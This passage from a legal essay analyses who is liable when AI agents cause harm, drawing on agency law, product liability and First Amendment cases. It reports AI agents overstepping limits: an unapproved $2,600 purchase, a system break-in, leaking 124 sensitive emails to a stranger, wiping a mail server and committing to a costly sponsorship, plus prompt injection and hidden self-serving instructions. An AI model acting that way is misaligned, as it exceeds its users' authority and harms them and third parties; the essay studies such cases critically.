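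She could still argue mistake, but she would probably lose, because the seller charged its advertised price and had no reason to know about her limit. Her case would be much stronger if the seller had programmed its site to recognize AI agents and show them higher prices. Even under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, a programmer who set out to exploit buyers' errors would have the knowledge that B2C2's programmer lacked.

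Her bank might reach a different conclusion from a court that hears the seller's claim. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorized if another person uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit. If an AI agent is not a person, the woman may have used the card herself and cannot rely on the limit. If the bank treats the AI agent like a human assistant, it must examine her instructions and what the seller could see to decide whether the agent had authority.

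Ratification raises a similar difficulty. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, the Ninth Circuit held that companies could not ratify an unlawful text message if the sender was not their legal agent and had not claimed to be. Read strictly, this rule means nobody can ratify a program's act. This would help the woman little, because a buyer who knowingly keeps and uses goods normally must pay for them anyway.

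### Air Canada and Workday

Businesses have tried to avoid responsibility for what their own software does. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a customer could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterward. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. According to Desai and Riedl's summary of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

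The first argument would have been poor even if Moffatt had spoken to a human clerk, since employers are regularly liable for what their clerks carelessly tell customers. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, and its decision does not bind other courts. The decision did not depend on treating the chatbot as a legal agent, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline itself had been careless.

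In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the legal agent is the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

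Federal employment laws define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in northern California, held that Workday could be liable as an employer's agent. The plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that employers handed over to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of software that merely carries out an employer's criteria, such as a spreadsheet filter. She wrote that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

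In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools had discriminated.

Lin did not need to decide whether a program can be a legal agent, because Workday is a company, which can consent, own property and pay damages. Her reasoning is therefore useful to people injured by a deployer's AI agent, who might otherwise be able to sue only the deployer. However, she was interpreting the word "agent" in employment statutes, and a court hearing a contract dispute would not have to give it the same meaning.

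### Agency law as a guide

Desai and Riedl use agency law "only by analogy", as a list of harms that engineers should prevent and goals that they should meet. They do not want courts to turn software into legal agents. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), compared implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what people want when their instructions are incomplete. The assistant choosing a courier and the AI agent choosing a coffee machine both must fill gaps in their instructions. Computer scientists had paid much less attention to loyalty, and to the outsiders an AI agent deals with, than to this problem.

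They think software can sometimes stay within limits better than people do. A human legal agent stays within a limit partly from fear of a lawsuit, while a program can have the limit built in. They particularly trust application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program makes requests of another. Because a shop decides which requests its API will accept, they argue, an AI agent cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation.

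That argument does not help much with the refund case. The second seller had no reason to refuse a $2,600 order, and its API would have had no information about the woman's limit. Some AI agents also click through ordinary web pages, where a shop may not notice that its customer is a machine. A spending check in the provider's harness or the payment system would be more useful.

Kolt also says he is not applying agency law directly to AI agents. He uses it, with the economics of delegation, to identify what can go wrong. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which products the AI agent may sell, how it may advertise them, or when it should check with the user. A human legal agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training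 AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. He doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as pay, monitoring and penalties, will work on software that acts very fast and does not fear punishment.

Desai and Riedl object that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and says little about third parties who contract with the principals' agents. The objection is fair about contracts, but Kolt does not ignore outsiders altogether. He wants AI agents to respect the interests of society as well as those of their users.

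### Consent, assets and several masters

Other critics doubt that the analogy holds even as a guide. The first difficulty is that a human legal agent can agree or refuse to serve, but an AI agent starts when someone runs it. Desai and Riedl accept this point, which is a serious obstacle under section 1.01 because that section requires both sides to consent.

Cheong and colleagues add that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Agency law uses people's self-interest to keep them loyal, and a program has no self-interest that a lawsuit could threaten. This is a good reason not to make the software liable, but a weaker one against vicarious liability. Many employees cannot pay for the damage they do either, but their employer pays, and so has a reason to hire carefully and supervise well. A provider or deployer that had to pay for its AI agent's wrongs would have the same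 reason to take care.

A third objection is that several parties direct an AI agent. The developer shapes its behavior through training, the provider through standing instructions and the user through a request. Strangers can influence it too, through prompt injection. Cheong and colleagues argue that this breaks the two-party relationship between principal and legal agent on which the law depends. The American Law Institute allows for more complicated arrangements, including coprincipals who together appoint one legal agent and subagents whom a legal agent appoints, but these still depend on people knowing about and accepting their roles. The woman has never seen the provider's standing instructions and cannot change them.

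Cheong and colleagues also list ways in which current AI agents fall short of a legal agent's duties. In one study, an AI agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after a stranger described a request as urgent. Another reset an entire mail server to delete a single message. Such failures will matter less to the argument as the software improves, but the objections about consent and assets would apply even to an AI agent that never made a mistake.

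The scope-of-employment test also fits AI agents poorly. Courts ask whether an employee's misconduct was a foreseeable risk of the job or purely personal, and they have treated drunkenness differently for sailors and truck drivers. An AI agent has no personal business to separate from its work. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper, concludes that it would be more natural to treat all of an AI agent's deviations as within the scope of employment and hold the provider fully responsible. Without a scope limit, though, vicarious liability comes close to a rule that the provider is liable for whatever its product does wrong.

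The earlier version also rejects the idea of making the AI agent a subagent of the provider. A subagent must be answerable to the user and put the user's interests ahead of the provider's. A program cannot be answerable, and providers train their models to put certain company rules above users' requests, partly for safety. That leaves the provider as the only plausible legal agent, since it can consent through its terms of service and has money to pay damages.

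Those same terms of service can weaken the arrangement. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that contracts can modify a legal agent's duties and that users of large platforms routinely agree to terms they had no chance to negotiate. Statutes prevent this in some trades. California, for example, licenses talent agents and forbids them to split fees with employers. Most work done by AI agents has no such protection. A user could still rely on section 8.06, under which a principal's consent to disloyal conduct is valid only if it follows disclosure of the material facts and concerns a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction. A general clause allowing the provider to act in its own interest would not meet that standard.

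## The view that the companies that build agents should answer

Several scholars conclude that the companies that develop and provide agents should be the main defendants, and that they are hard to hold liable under agency law. In the refund case, the customer wrote only one sentence. The developer chose the data and rewards that trained the model, and the provider wrote the model's standing instructions, gave it tools and decided when the agent would stop to ask her anything.

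Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls those who design, build and market an AI agent its "shadow principals." They have a persistent, hidden but incomplete influence on its behavior while it is supposedly acting for the user. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favor retailers that share revenue with the developer. Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, would keep agency law but adapt its tools, including the duty of loyalty, so that courts could impose duties on these companies. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the same phrase three months earlier for a wider group that included platforms and advertisers.

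Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, puts more weight on training. He argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage, from setting a model's training goal to monitoring the finished product. He would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the result was. He thinks agency law works well between a deployer and its AI agent, but finds it unclear how that law applies to the company whose training shaped the agent's tendencies. He writes that the company in *Mobley* "was held liable", which overstates his support in the courts, because Judge Lin has only let that case proceed. Safe products also reflect somebody's intentions, so a plaintiff still has to show what was wrong with a company's choice.

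### What a plaintiff must prove

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. A provider would struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable after OpenAI's AI agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It could argue more plausibly that nobody in the industry yet knows how to prevent one. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of AI agents, found that developers have little support for controlling those risks without restricting what the agents can do.

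That evidence would help a provider, but industry custom is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most owners did not supply radios. A spending limit is also much easier to build than a model that never misreads an instruction.

A plaintiff can instead claim that the product's design was defective. Many courts ask whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits, and the plaintiff usually has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the harm. According to The Regulatory Review, Desai and Riedl want AI agents to tell users what they plan to do before acting, which could serve as that alternative. The provider would reply that an agent that asks about everything saves users no work. A jury could accept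 that and still find that asking before a $2,600 purchase would be only a small burden.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues* (2025) contrasts products, where liability is strict and covers everyone in the supply chain, with services, where courts ask whether the supplier took reasonable care. Strict liability differs less from a reasonable-care standard in design claims, because deciding whether a safer design was reasonable is close to deciding whether the designer was careful. Supply-chain liability matters more, since a plaintiff may be able to sue a seller that did not create the defect.

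For a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the company did not warn users of a specific risk of using the product, or of foreseeably misusing it, and that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" would hardly tell the customer that her AI agent might enter a stranger's computer system. But a better warning would reach only her, so the shop's safety would depend on her heeding it.

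The last route is concerted action. Under section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a defendant can be liable for harm from another person's wrong in any of these situations:

- The defendant acted with that person under a common design.
- The defendant knew that the person's conduct was a breach of duty and gave substantial help or encouragement.
- The defendant gave substantial help toward the wrongful result, and its own conduct was also a breach of duty to the victim.

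Because software cannot commit a tort, the other person would normally have to be the user. The customer in the refund case planned nothing wrongful, so this route would do little to help the shop. It works better when a user tells an AI agent to spread lies about a competitor, though the provider will rarely know about a particular user's plan. The Supreme Court applied similar rules in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) and refused to hold Twitter, Facebook and Google liable for aiding an Islamic State attack, although the group had used their services.

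### Pleading a product

A plaintiff who brings a product claim alleges that something worked badly, regardless of what it told anyone. Section 230 may not apply to such a claim, as the suit over Snapchat's speed filter showed. The tort rules for publishers protect the contents of a book, but a court can treat a missing safety check as something other than content. The First Amendment is also a weaker defense if the claim does not depend on a message.

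Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* describes how courts came to accept some of these arguments. They had long refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was not a product, but distinguished it from aeronautical charts, which pilots use almost like a compass. In *Rodgers v. Laura & John Arnold Foundation* (2019), a federal trial court refused to treat an algorithm as a product. The algorithm advised judges on whom to release before trial, and the court regarded its results as information and guidance that the judges could ignore.

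The $2,600 order is more like the chart than the mushroom guide because nobody read the order and chose to believe it, and no judge intervened between the software and the result.

Henson finds that courts have recently become more willing to separate a product's functions from its content. In 2023, the federal trial court handling the social media addiction cases rejected both sides' requests to rule on platforms as a whole. It compared missing age checks and parental controls to missing child-proof caps, and let those claims proceed. But it held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and the timing of notifications about other people's posts. In *Garcia* (2025), another federal court treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

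A New York appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms* (2025). The plaintiffs said that recommendation algorithms had shown an 18-year-old increasingly violent material before he committed a mass shooting. The court held that the claims could not be separated from the extremist content, and warned that allowing such claims would mean "the end of the Internet as we know it". Two judges dissented.

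Henson's evidence of a trend is limited. She began with 213 lawsuits in a database of AI litigation and kept nine after applying her criteria, though one of the nine combined 1,745 individual suits. Most were at an early stage, as she acknowledges, and a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss has not yet proved that anything was defective.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided one such case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters for her depression and other problems. The companies pointed to abuse at home and said her therapist had never recorded social media use as a factor.

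Jurors had to find only that the plaintiff's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her illness, not that the apps alone had caused it. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve sided with her on every question about negligence and failure to warn. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the punitive damages as $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

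On June 9, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The judge found substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. The judge had also repeatedly told the jury not to base liability on anything Section 230 protects. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

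The appeals will be hard to predict, partly because the jury heard about infinite scrolling, which the federal court had treated as protected in 2023. The case was also a test case for about 2,000 others, and the next jury may see the medical evidence differently.

A claim about the $2,600 order would be simpler in one respect, because the customer objects only to a payment. Kaley's lawyers had to separate the effect of Instagram's design from the effect of what people posted on it.

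### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

Some torts require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard when software chose the words or the act. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They also propose that, where the law would require knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts ask instead whether the people who designed and used the program acted reasonably.

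Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that someone accused of making threats online had understood how the words might be taken, because people who fear a mistaken conviction may censor themselves. A program, they say, has no liberty to lose and does not censor itself out of fear. They would treat a model that invents crimes as a defectively designed product, and a warning would not excuse a careless design. They would expect its makers to select training data carefully, test the model, filter its output and keep updating it.

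Ayres and Balkin's argument about the chilling effect is incomplete, because liability can deter the company from allowing speech even if it cannot deter the program. A developer liable for every careless falsehood about a senator might train its model to say nothing about senators. They answer that listeners' rights do not justify a test based on intentions that a program lacks, but this does not address the developer's incentive. The Constitution also requires the actual-malice rule for public figures, so a state court could not drop it for them unless the output fell outside the First Amendment.

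The proposal works better for purchases and logins. Requiring a provider to take reasonable care over an order does not silence anyone, and Ayres and Balkin argue persuasively that a business should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. This approach is more selective than a general presumption, and it could matter for the break-in because some claims over unauthorized access depend on intent.

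### *Acting with AI* and the Davos sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a real case that closely resembles the $2,600 order. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

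Yao would examine the exact step that caused the harm, using questions that tort law already asks. Who controlled the step, and had the user authorized it? Did someone reasonably rely on the AI agent's advice? Was the harm foreseeable, and how far had the AI agent departed from its task? The answers lead to different rules:

- If the user directed each step, the AI agent was a tool, and ordinary product law applies.
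- If the user set a goal and the AI agent chose how to reach it, the user resembles someone who hires an independent contractor. Responsibility for a harmful method may fall on the developer or deployer, unless the user knowingly approved it.
- If a professional followed the AI agent's advice, blame depends on whether the product disclosed its sources and uncertainty, and whether the professional checked them.
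- If the AI agent pursued an aim nobody had given it, the user is not responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

The Davos sponsorship falls under the contractor rule because it was a way of getting Heyneman to the event. The $2,600 order also falls under it. The main evidence would be the log of prompts, tool calls and approvals, and a court could draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep one.

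Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An AI agent would have to get confirmation before any high-risk step, disclose its uncertainty, check during long tasks that it was still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody could secretly alter. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask permission for some technical operations. The standard would extend such checks to making large payments and publishing factual claims about people.

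The standard is more convincing than the analogies behind it. Yao compares the AI agent to a contractor, and the developer to a company that gave the contractor dangerous tools and set no limits on their use. But a company that equips a plumber is not normally liable for the plumber's mistakes unless it was careless or supplied something defective, so the comparison does not show what the developer did wrong. An employer can also escape liability when an employee abandons the job for a private errand, but that rule does not make whoever trained the employee strictly liable. A better reason to hold the company responsible is that it, unlike the customer, could have installed the check.

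### Herbosch and the proof of causation

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Maarten Herbosch (2025) argues that existing tort law can handle most of these disputes with modest changes. He criticizes colleagues for assuming that unpredictable software needs new rules. In his economic analysis, AI mostly resembles traditional products, and difficulties arise mainly with very complex systems and with those whose benefits go largely to outsiders. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may offer too little of a useful product.

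One of Herbosch's changes would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would help plaintiffs considerably because they would not have to propose a better design. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful it was. Training data fits this category awkwardly, since a cracked bottle differs from the others in its batch, while every copy of a model shares the same training. Plaintiffs would also need access to the data, which developers guard closely.

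Critics object that nobody can prove why a model acted as it did, or could have predicted that it would. Herbosch compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have cured the patient, and courts have found ways to decide such cases. Yao cites the scholar Anat Lior, who argues that courts can ask whether a general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test may establish a duty but doubts that it can divide the blame among several companies and a user. A California law, AB 316, also bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense in itself.

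How hard the case is to prove depends on which defect the customer alleges. If she blames the model's training, she must show that different training would have prevented the order, which may take experts and years of discovery. If she blames the missing spending check, she only has to show that she would have refused to pay $2,600, and her $500 limit is good evidence of that. The provider, which writes the harness, is therefore easier to sue than the developer, even if Hilbert is right that training often matters more.

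### Losses of money alone

Kaley sued over damage to her health, but the customer has lost only money. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the classic statement of strict product liability, covers "physical harm" to people and property. Under the economic-loss rule, courts generally limit buyers with purely financial losses to contract claims. Courts are also reluctant to compensate strangers for such losses under negligence law. A product or negligence claim might therefore not cover the shop's cost of investigating the break-in, unless the shop could persuade a court that deleted or altered data was damaged property.

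Even for social media, the new product claims do not help every plaintiff. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a state appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health.

Plaintiffs can bring other claims. The customer has a contract with the provider, and the shop can sue for defamation over the review. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some civil suits over computer break-ins, usually only if the losses reach $5,000 in a year. Someone who loses money by relying on false business information can sometimes sue for negligent misrepresentation. But these claims have their own requirements, and plaintiffs who rely on them lose much of the advantage of strict liability. This objection is serious for shopping and office agents, but much weaker for agents that control vehicles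 or medical equipment.

### Terms that pass the risk to users

A provider can also limit what it owes by contract. Its terms may cap damages, require arbitration and make the user responsible for everything the AI agent does. American courts are reluctant to enforce such limits against consumers physically injured by a product, but they often enforce them for financial losses. In those cases, the customer might have to argue that the terms were unconscionable or rely on a consumer-protection statute.

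The shop never agreed to the provider's terms with the customer, so those terms cannot take away the shop's claims. They may, however, contain an indemnity clause, which requires the customer to reimburse the provider for whatever it pays the shop. If a court enforced the clause, the company that designed the AI agent could pass the whole bill to a person who typed one sentence. Most users could not afford to pay it, so the provider would still have some reason to be careful.

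Yao would honor a waiver only if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A user who had a real chance to review each step and knowingly switched to an autonomous mode might recover less, or nothing. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover invented accusations against a third party. This would be a sensible rule for courts, though under current contract law clicking "I agree" often binds people to terms they never read.

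### Open-weight developers

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. These developers cannot add a spending check to the software that someone else builds around the model, see what an AI agent is doing or recall copies that people have downloaded. If they owed the same duties as the provider of a finished product, many might stop publishing weights. Henson warns that businesses that cannot insure themselves could be ruined by unexpected claims, and that standard insurance policies do not cover some harm from algorithms.

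The best reply is to match each duty to what a company controls. Ayres and Balkin separate the company that pretrains a model from those that fine-tune it or offer it to users, and compare them to firms that jointly make a finished product. Yao would require logs from whoever controls the logging. Under this approach, an open-weight developer would have to choose data carefully, test the model and disclose its dangers, while the company that connected it to a bank account would answer for failing to add a check on spending. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also limits product liability to things "distributed commercially", which may exclude a hobbyist who gives a model away. A company that releases free weights to attract paying customers would find it harder to rely on that limit.

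Dividing the duties this way protects open-weight developers better than it protects victims. No single provider was in charge of MJ Rathbun, so unless Scott Shambaugh could trace the harm to a flaw in one of the agent's parts, he would have to sue the operator, who has never given a name.

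## Whether words that operate a machine are protected speech

A company that cannot use Section 230 can still invoke the First Amendment, even if the plaintiff calls its AI agent a defective product. A product or negligence claim may therefore depend on whether the AI agent's output is speech. A court that finds it is speech must then decide how strongly the Constitution protects it. Otherwise, a state can regulate the output like most other business activity.

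Judges considered similar questions years ago in disputes over a trading program, decryption code and flight charts.

### Trading signals

In 1989 a company called AVCO began selling Recurrence, a system for trading currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency later at a set price. The first two versions were books and the later ones were software. Customers connected the program to a service that supplied live market prices, and the program displayed "buy" or "sell". In its advertisements, AVCO told customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing". In one, it said the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, but that figure came from simulated trades. People who followed the signals lost substantial sums.

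The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of these markets, sued AVCO and its owner, Anthony Vartuli, for fraud and for not registering as a commodity trading advisor. Vartuli argued that the signals were speech and that the government could not require him to register before speaking. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and rarely allow one.

In the Second Circuit's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), Judge Sack upheld the fraud findings because the Constitution does not protect misleading advertisements. AVCO's trading signals were a harder problem because they did more than advertise a product. Sack accepted that the signals used language, but AVCO had sold them to people who were supposed to obey them automatically, "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". He concluded that none of the usual reasons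 for protecting speech, such as the pursuit of truth or the working of democracy, applied to them. He also wrote that the constitutional answer would be the same if the signals had triggered the trades electronically.

That comparison nearly describes a tool call, although in Vartuli's case a customer or broker still placed each order. Sack also relied heavily on how AVCO had marketed the program. A provider that tells users to leave its AI agent running while they sleep gives a court similar evidence.

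Sack limited the ruling. Some customers had probably treated the signals as advice, and for them the signals might well have been protected speech. He noted that officers, doctors and restaurant customers all give instructions, and said courts should examine each kind closely before denying it protection. He also sent back part of the order against AVCO, because it would have required the company to register even to publish the program as a commentary on the markets.

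A year earlier, Ricardo Urbina, a federal judge in Washington, had struck down the same registration requirement for a group that included newsletter publishers and software developers. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he noted that the publishers did not "exercise judgment" on behalf of their customers. An AI agent that trades in its user's account comes much closer to exercising judgment on the user's behalf.

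### Decryption code

The same appeals court returned to the subject in 2001. Film studios had encrypted their DVDs, and a program called DeCSS could unlock them. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS on the magazine's website, although a 1998 copyright statute forbids supplying such tools. He argued that code is speech, just as a recipe or a blueprint is.

In *Universal v Corley*, the court agreed that code can be speech. Programmers learn by reading it and use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use written notes. But a recipe produces nothing until a cook has read it, decided to use it and done the work, whereas code can run after a single click. The court therefore treated DeCSS as partly expression and partly function. It held that Congress had regulated only the function, just as it could ban keys that open jail cells even if some had slogans on them.

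A law aimed at a message must normally serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The law against DeCSS faced an easier test, usually called intermediate scrutiny, which required it to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Corley lost, even though the government might have targeted people who used the program instead of those who published it.

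The court also explained its earlier ruling on Recurrence. It said that a programmer's communication with a program's user may or may not be protected, and communication with other programmers can be, but communication with the computer itself is "never protected". That phrase cannot be quite literal, because every email also contains instructions to a computer. A more workable reading is that protection depends on how the harm in the lawsuit came about. A libelous email causes harm through the person who reads it, while DeCSS unlocks a disc even if nobody reads the code.

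### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

Judges have drawn a similar division in tort law, partly with the First Amendment in mind. In 1988 two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book.

The plaintiffs lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Judge Sneed wrote that the paper and print in a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. He feared that authors would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every injury regardless of fault. The plaintiffs proposed limiting this liability to how-to books about dangerous activities, but Sneed did not think a court could separate those from other books of advice. He also rejected the negligence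 claim.

The plaintiffs had a better argument in a line of cases about charts for pilots. Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co*, a summary for law students, describes a Bonanza Airlines plane that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing everyone aboard. The airline's insurer blamed the approach chart, which Jeppesen had published. The chart's words and figures were correct, but its two drawings looked as if they shared a scale, when one covered 15 miles and the other three. In 1981 the appeals court treated the chart as a product, though it reversed the judgment for the insurer on other grounds.

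It took the same view of the chart in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), after a crash near Cold Bay, Alaska. Jeppesen had drawn the chart from Federal Aviation Administration data, according to *Spatial Products* (2008), a post on a blog about the law of maps and location data. A jury still found against Jeppesen. The case suggests that a company can be liable for a defective tool even if the tool uses someone else's information, as an AI agent does when it takes a price from a web page.

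Sneed accepted these rulings but said that a chart is like a compass, while the mushroom guide is like a book about how to use a compass. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be like a compass. He noted that a compass can injure its owner by leading them over a cliff as well as by exploding.

A pilot does read a chart, just as AVCO's customers read the signals on their screens. In both cases a person had to act on the words, but nobody expected that person to question them. A mushroom hunter is supposed to compare the specimen with the description and then decide whether to eat it, whereas a pilot descending through cloud cannot check where the mountain is. The distinction is not sharp, because the people who ate the mushrooms seem to have trusted their book completely, but it is clearer when nobody reads the words at all.

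### Applying the cases to a tool call

In the refund case, no person read the model's text before it became a $2,600 order. Under *Vartuli*, the text was a trigger and not protected speech. A court that followed *Corley* would probably reach the same result in more steps. A duty to check the spending limit concerns what the text does, and it would apply equally whether the item is a coffee machine or a political biography. The duty would easily pass intermediate scrutiny because it protects people from payments they did not approve and hardly restricts expression.

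The staff login is an even clearer case. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and the combination to a safe, and a password has the same purpose.

Suppose the harness had shown the woman the order and she had clicked "approve". Her decision would have come between the text and the payment, but the purchase would still be conduct, because under *Corley* a momentary human action does not turn code into pure expression. The text in the approval box, however, would be addressed to her. If it gave the wrong price, her claim would be about a false statement, though the First Amendment would give the provider little protection for a misleading statement about a sale.

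Operating a machine can count as speech. In *Bland v. Roberts* (2013), the Fourth Circuit held that a sheriff's deputy had spoken when he clicked "like" on the Facebook page of the sheriff's election opponent, because other people could see the click and understand it. A user who tells an AI agent to do the same should keep that protection. But the protection comes from the message that people receive, and nobody learned the woman's opinions from the order for the coffee machine.

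The false review was written for people to read, so ordinary First Amendment rules apply to it. The shop would have to prove fault, but the Constitution does not bar its defamation claim.

### Who is speaking when a model writes

Even when people read a model's output, scholars disagree about whether anyone with constitutional rights is speaking. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are inclined to protect the output. They rely on the rights of people, including the developer, whose training choices shape the answers, and users, who may use the model to write what they want to say, rather than on any rights of the program itself. They give particular weight to users' right to receive information.

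People can have a right to receive speech even when the speaker has no right of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which people had to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, a law forbidding chatbots to discuss abortion would restrict people who want to read about it. This is the most persuasive argument for protecting model output, because it does not require identifying an author.

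Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that developers build models that can write almost anything, so a particular answer does not express the company's message, and the model has no message of its own. He also worries that courts would strike down AI safety laws if every output had full protection. He does not think listeners' interests alone justify that result.

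Austin and Levy, whose work Hilbert discusses, would require "speech certainty", meaning that speakers must know what they said when they said it. An engineer cannot know that about a language model's output. Hilbert estimates that there are about 10 to the power of 640,000 possible full-length prompts to GPT-4, an older model. He also doubts that people always meet the standard, because brain activity often precedes a conscious intention to act by a few hundred milliseconds. The test is also too strict as a general rule because a live television broadcast is still speech, even though the station does not know what a guest will say. Still, the provider's position on the review is weaker because nobody at the company knew about the review or wanted to publish it.

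The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, treated selecting and arranging other people's posts as the companies' own expression. She did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online.

In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett imagined a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets a language model work out what is hateful. She questioned whether a human being with First Amendment rights had then made an expressive choice. The connection to a human speaker is much stronger if people set the standard and software only applies it. Her opinion left the question open and does not bind other courts, but an AI agent that makes an unplanned purchase looks more like the language model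 in her example than like software applying a standard people set.

The majority's reasoning in *Moody* can also weaken companies' protection under Section 230. Henson notes that the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* in its Section 230 ruling against TikTok, and a provider that calls a model's output its own expression takes the same risk. For the $2,600 order, the provider could lose both its First Amendment and Section 230 defenses, because its own model composed the order and no human read it.

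### The ruling in *Garcia*

The first prominent ruling on chatbot output came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot playing Daenerys, a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists product liability and wrongful death among her claims.

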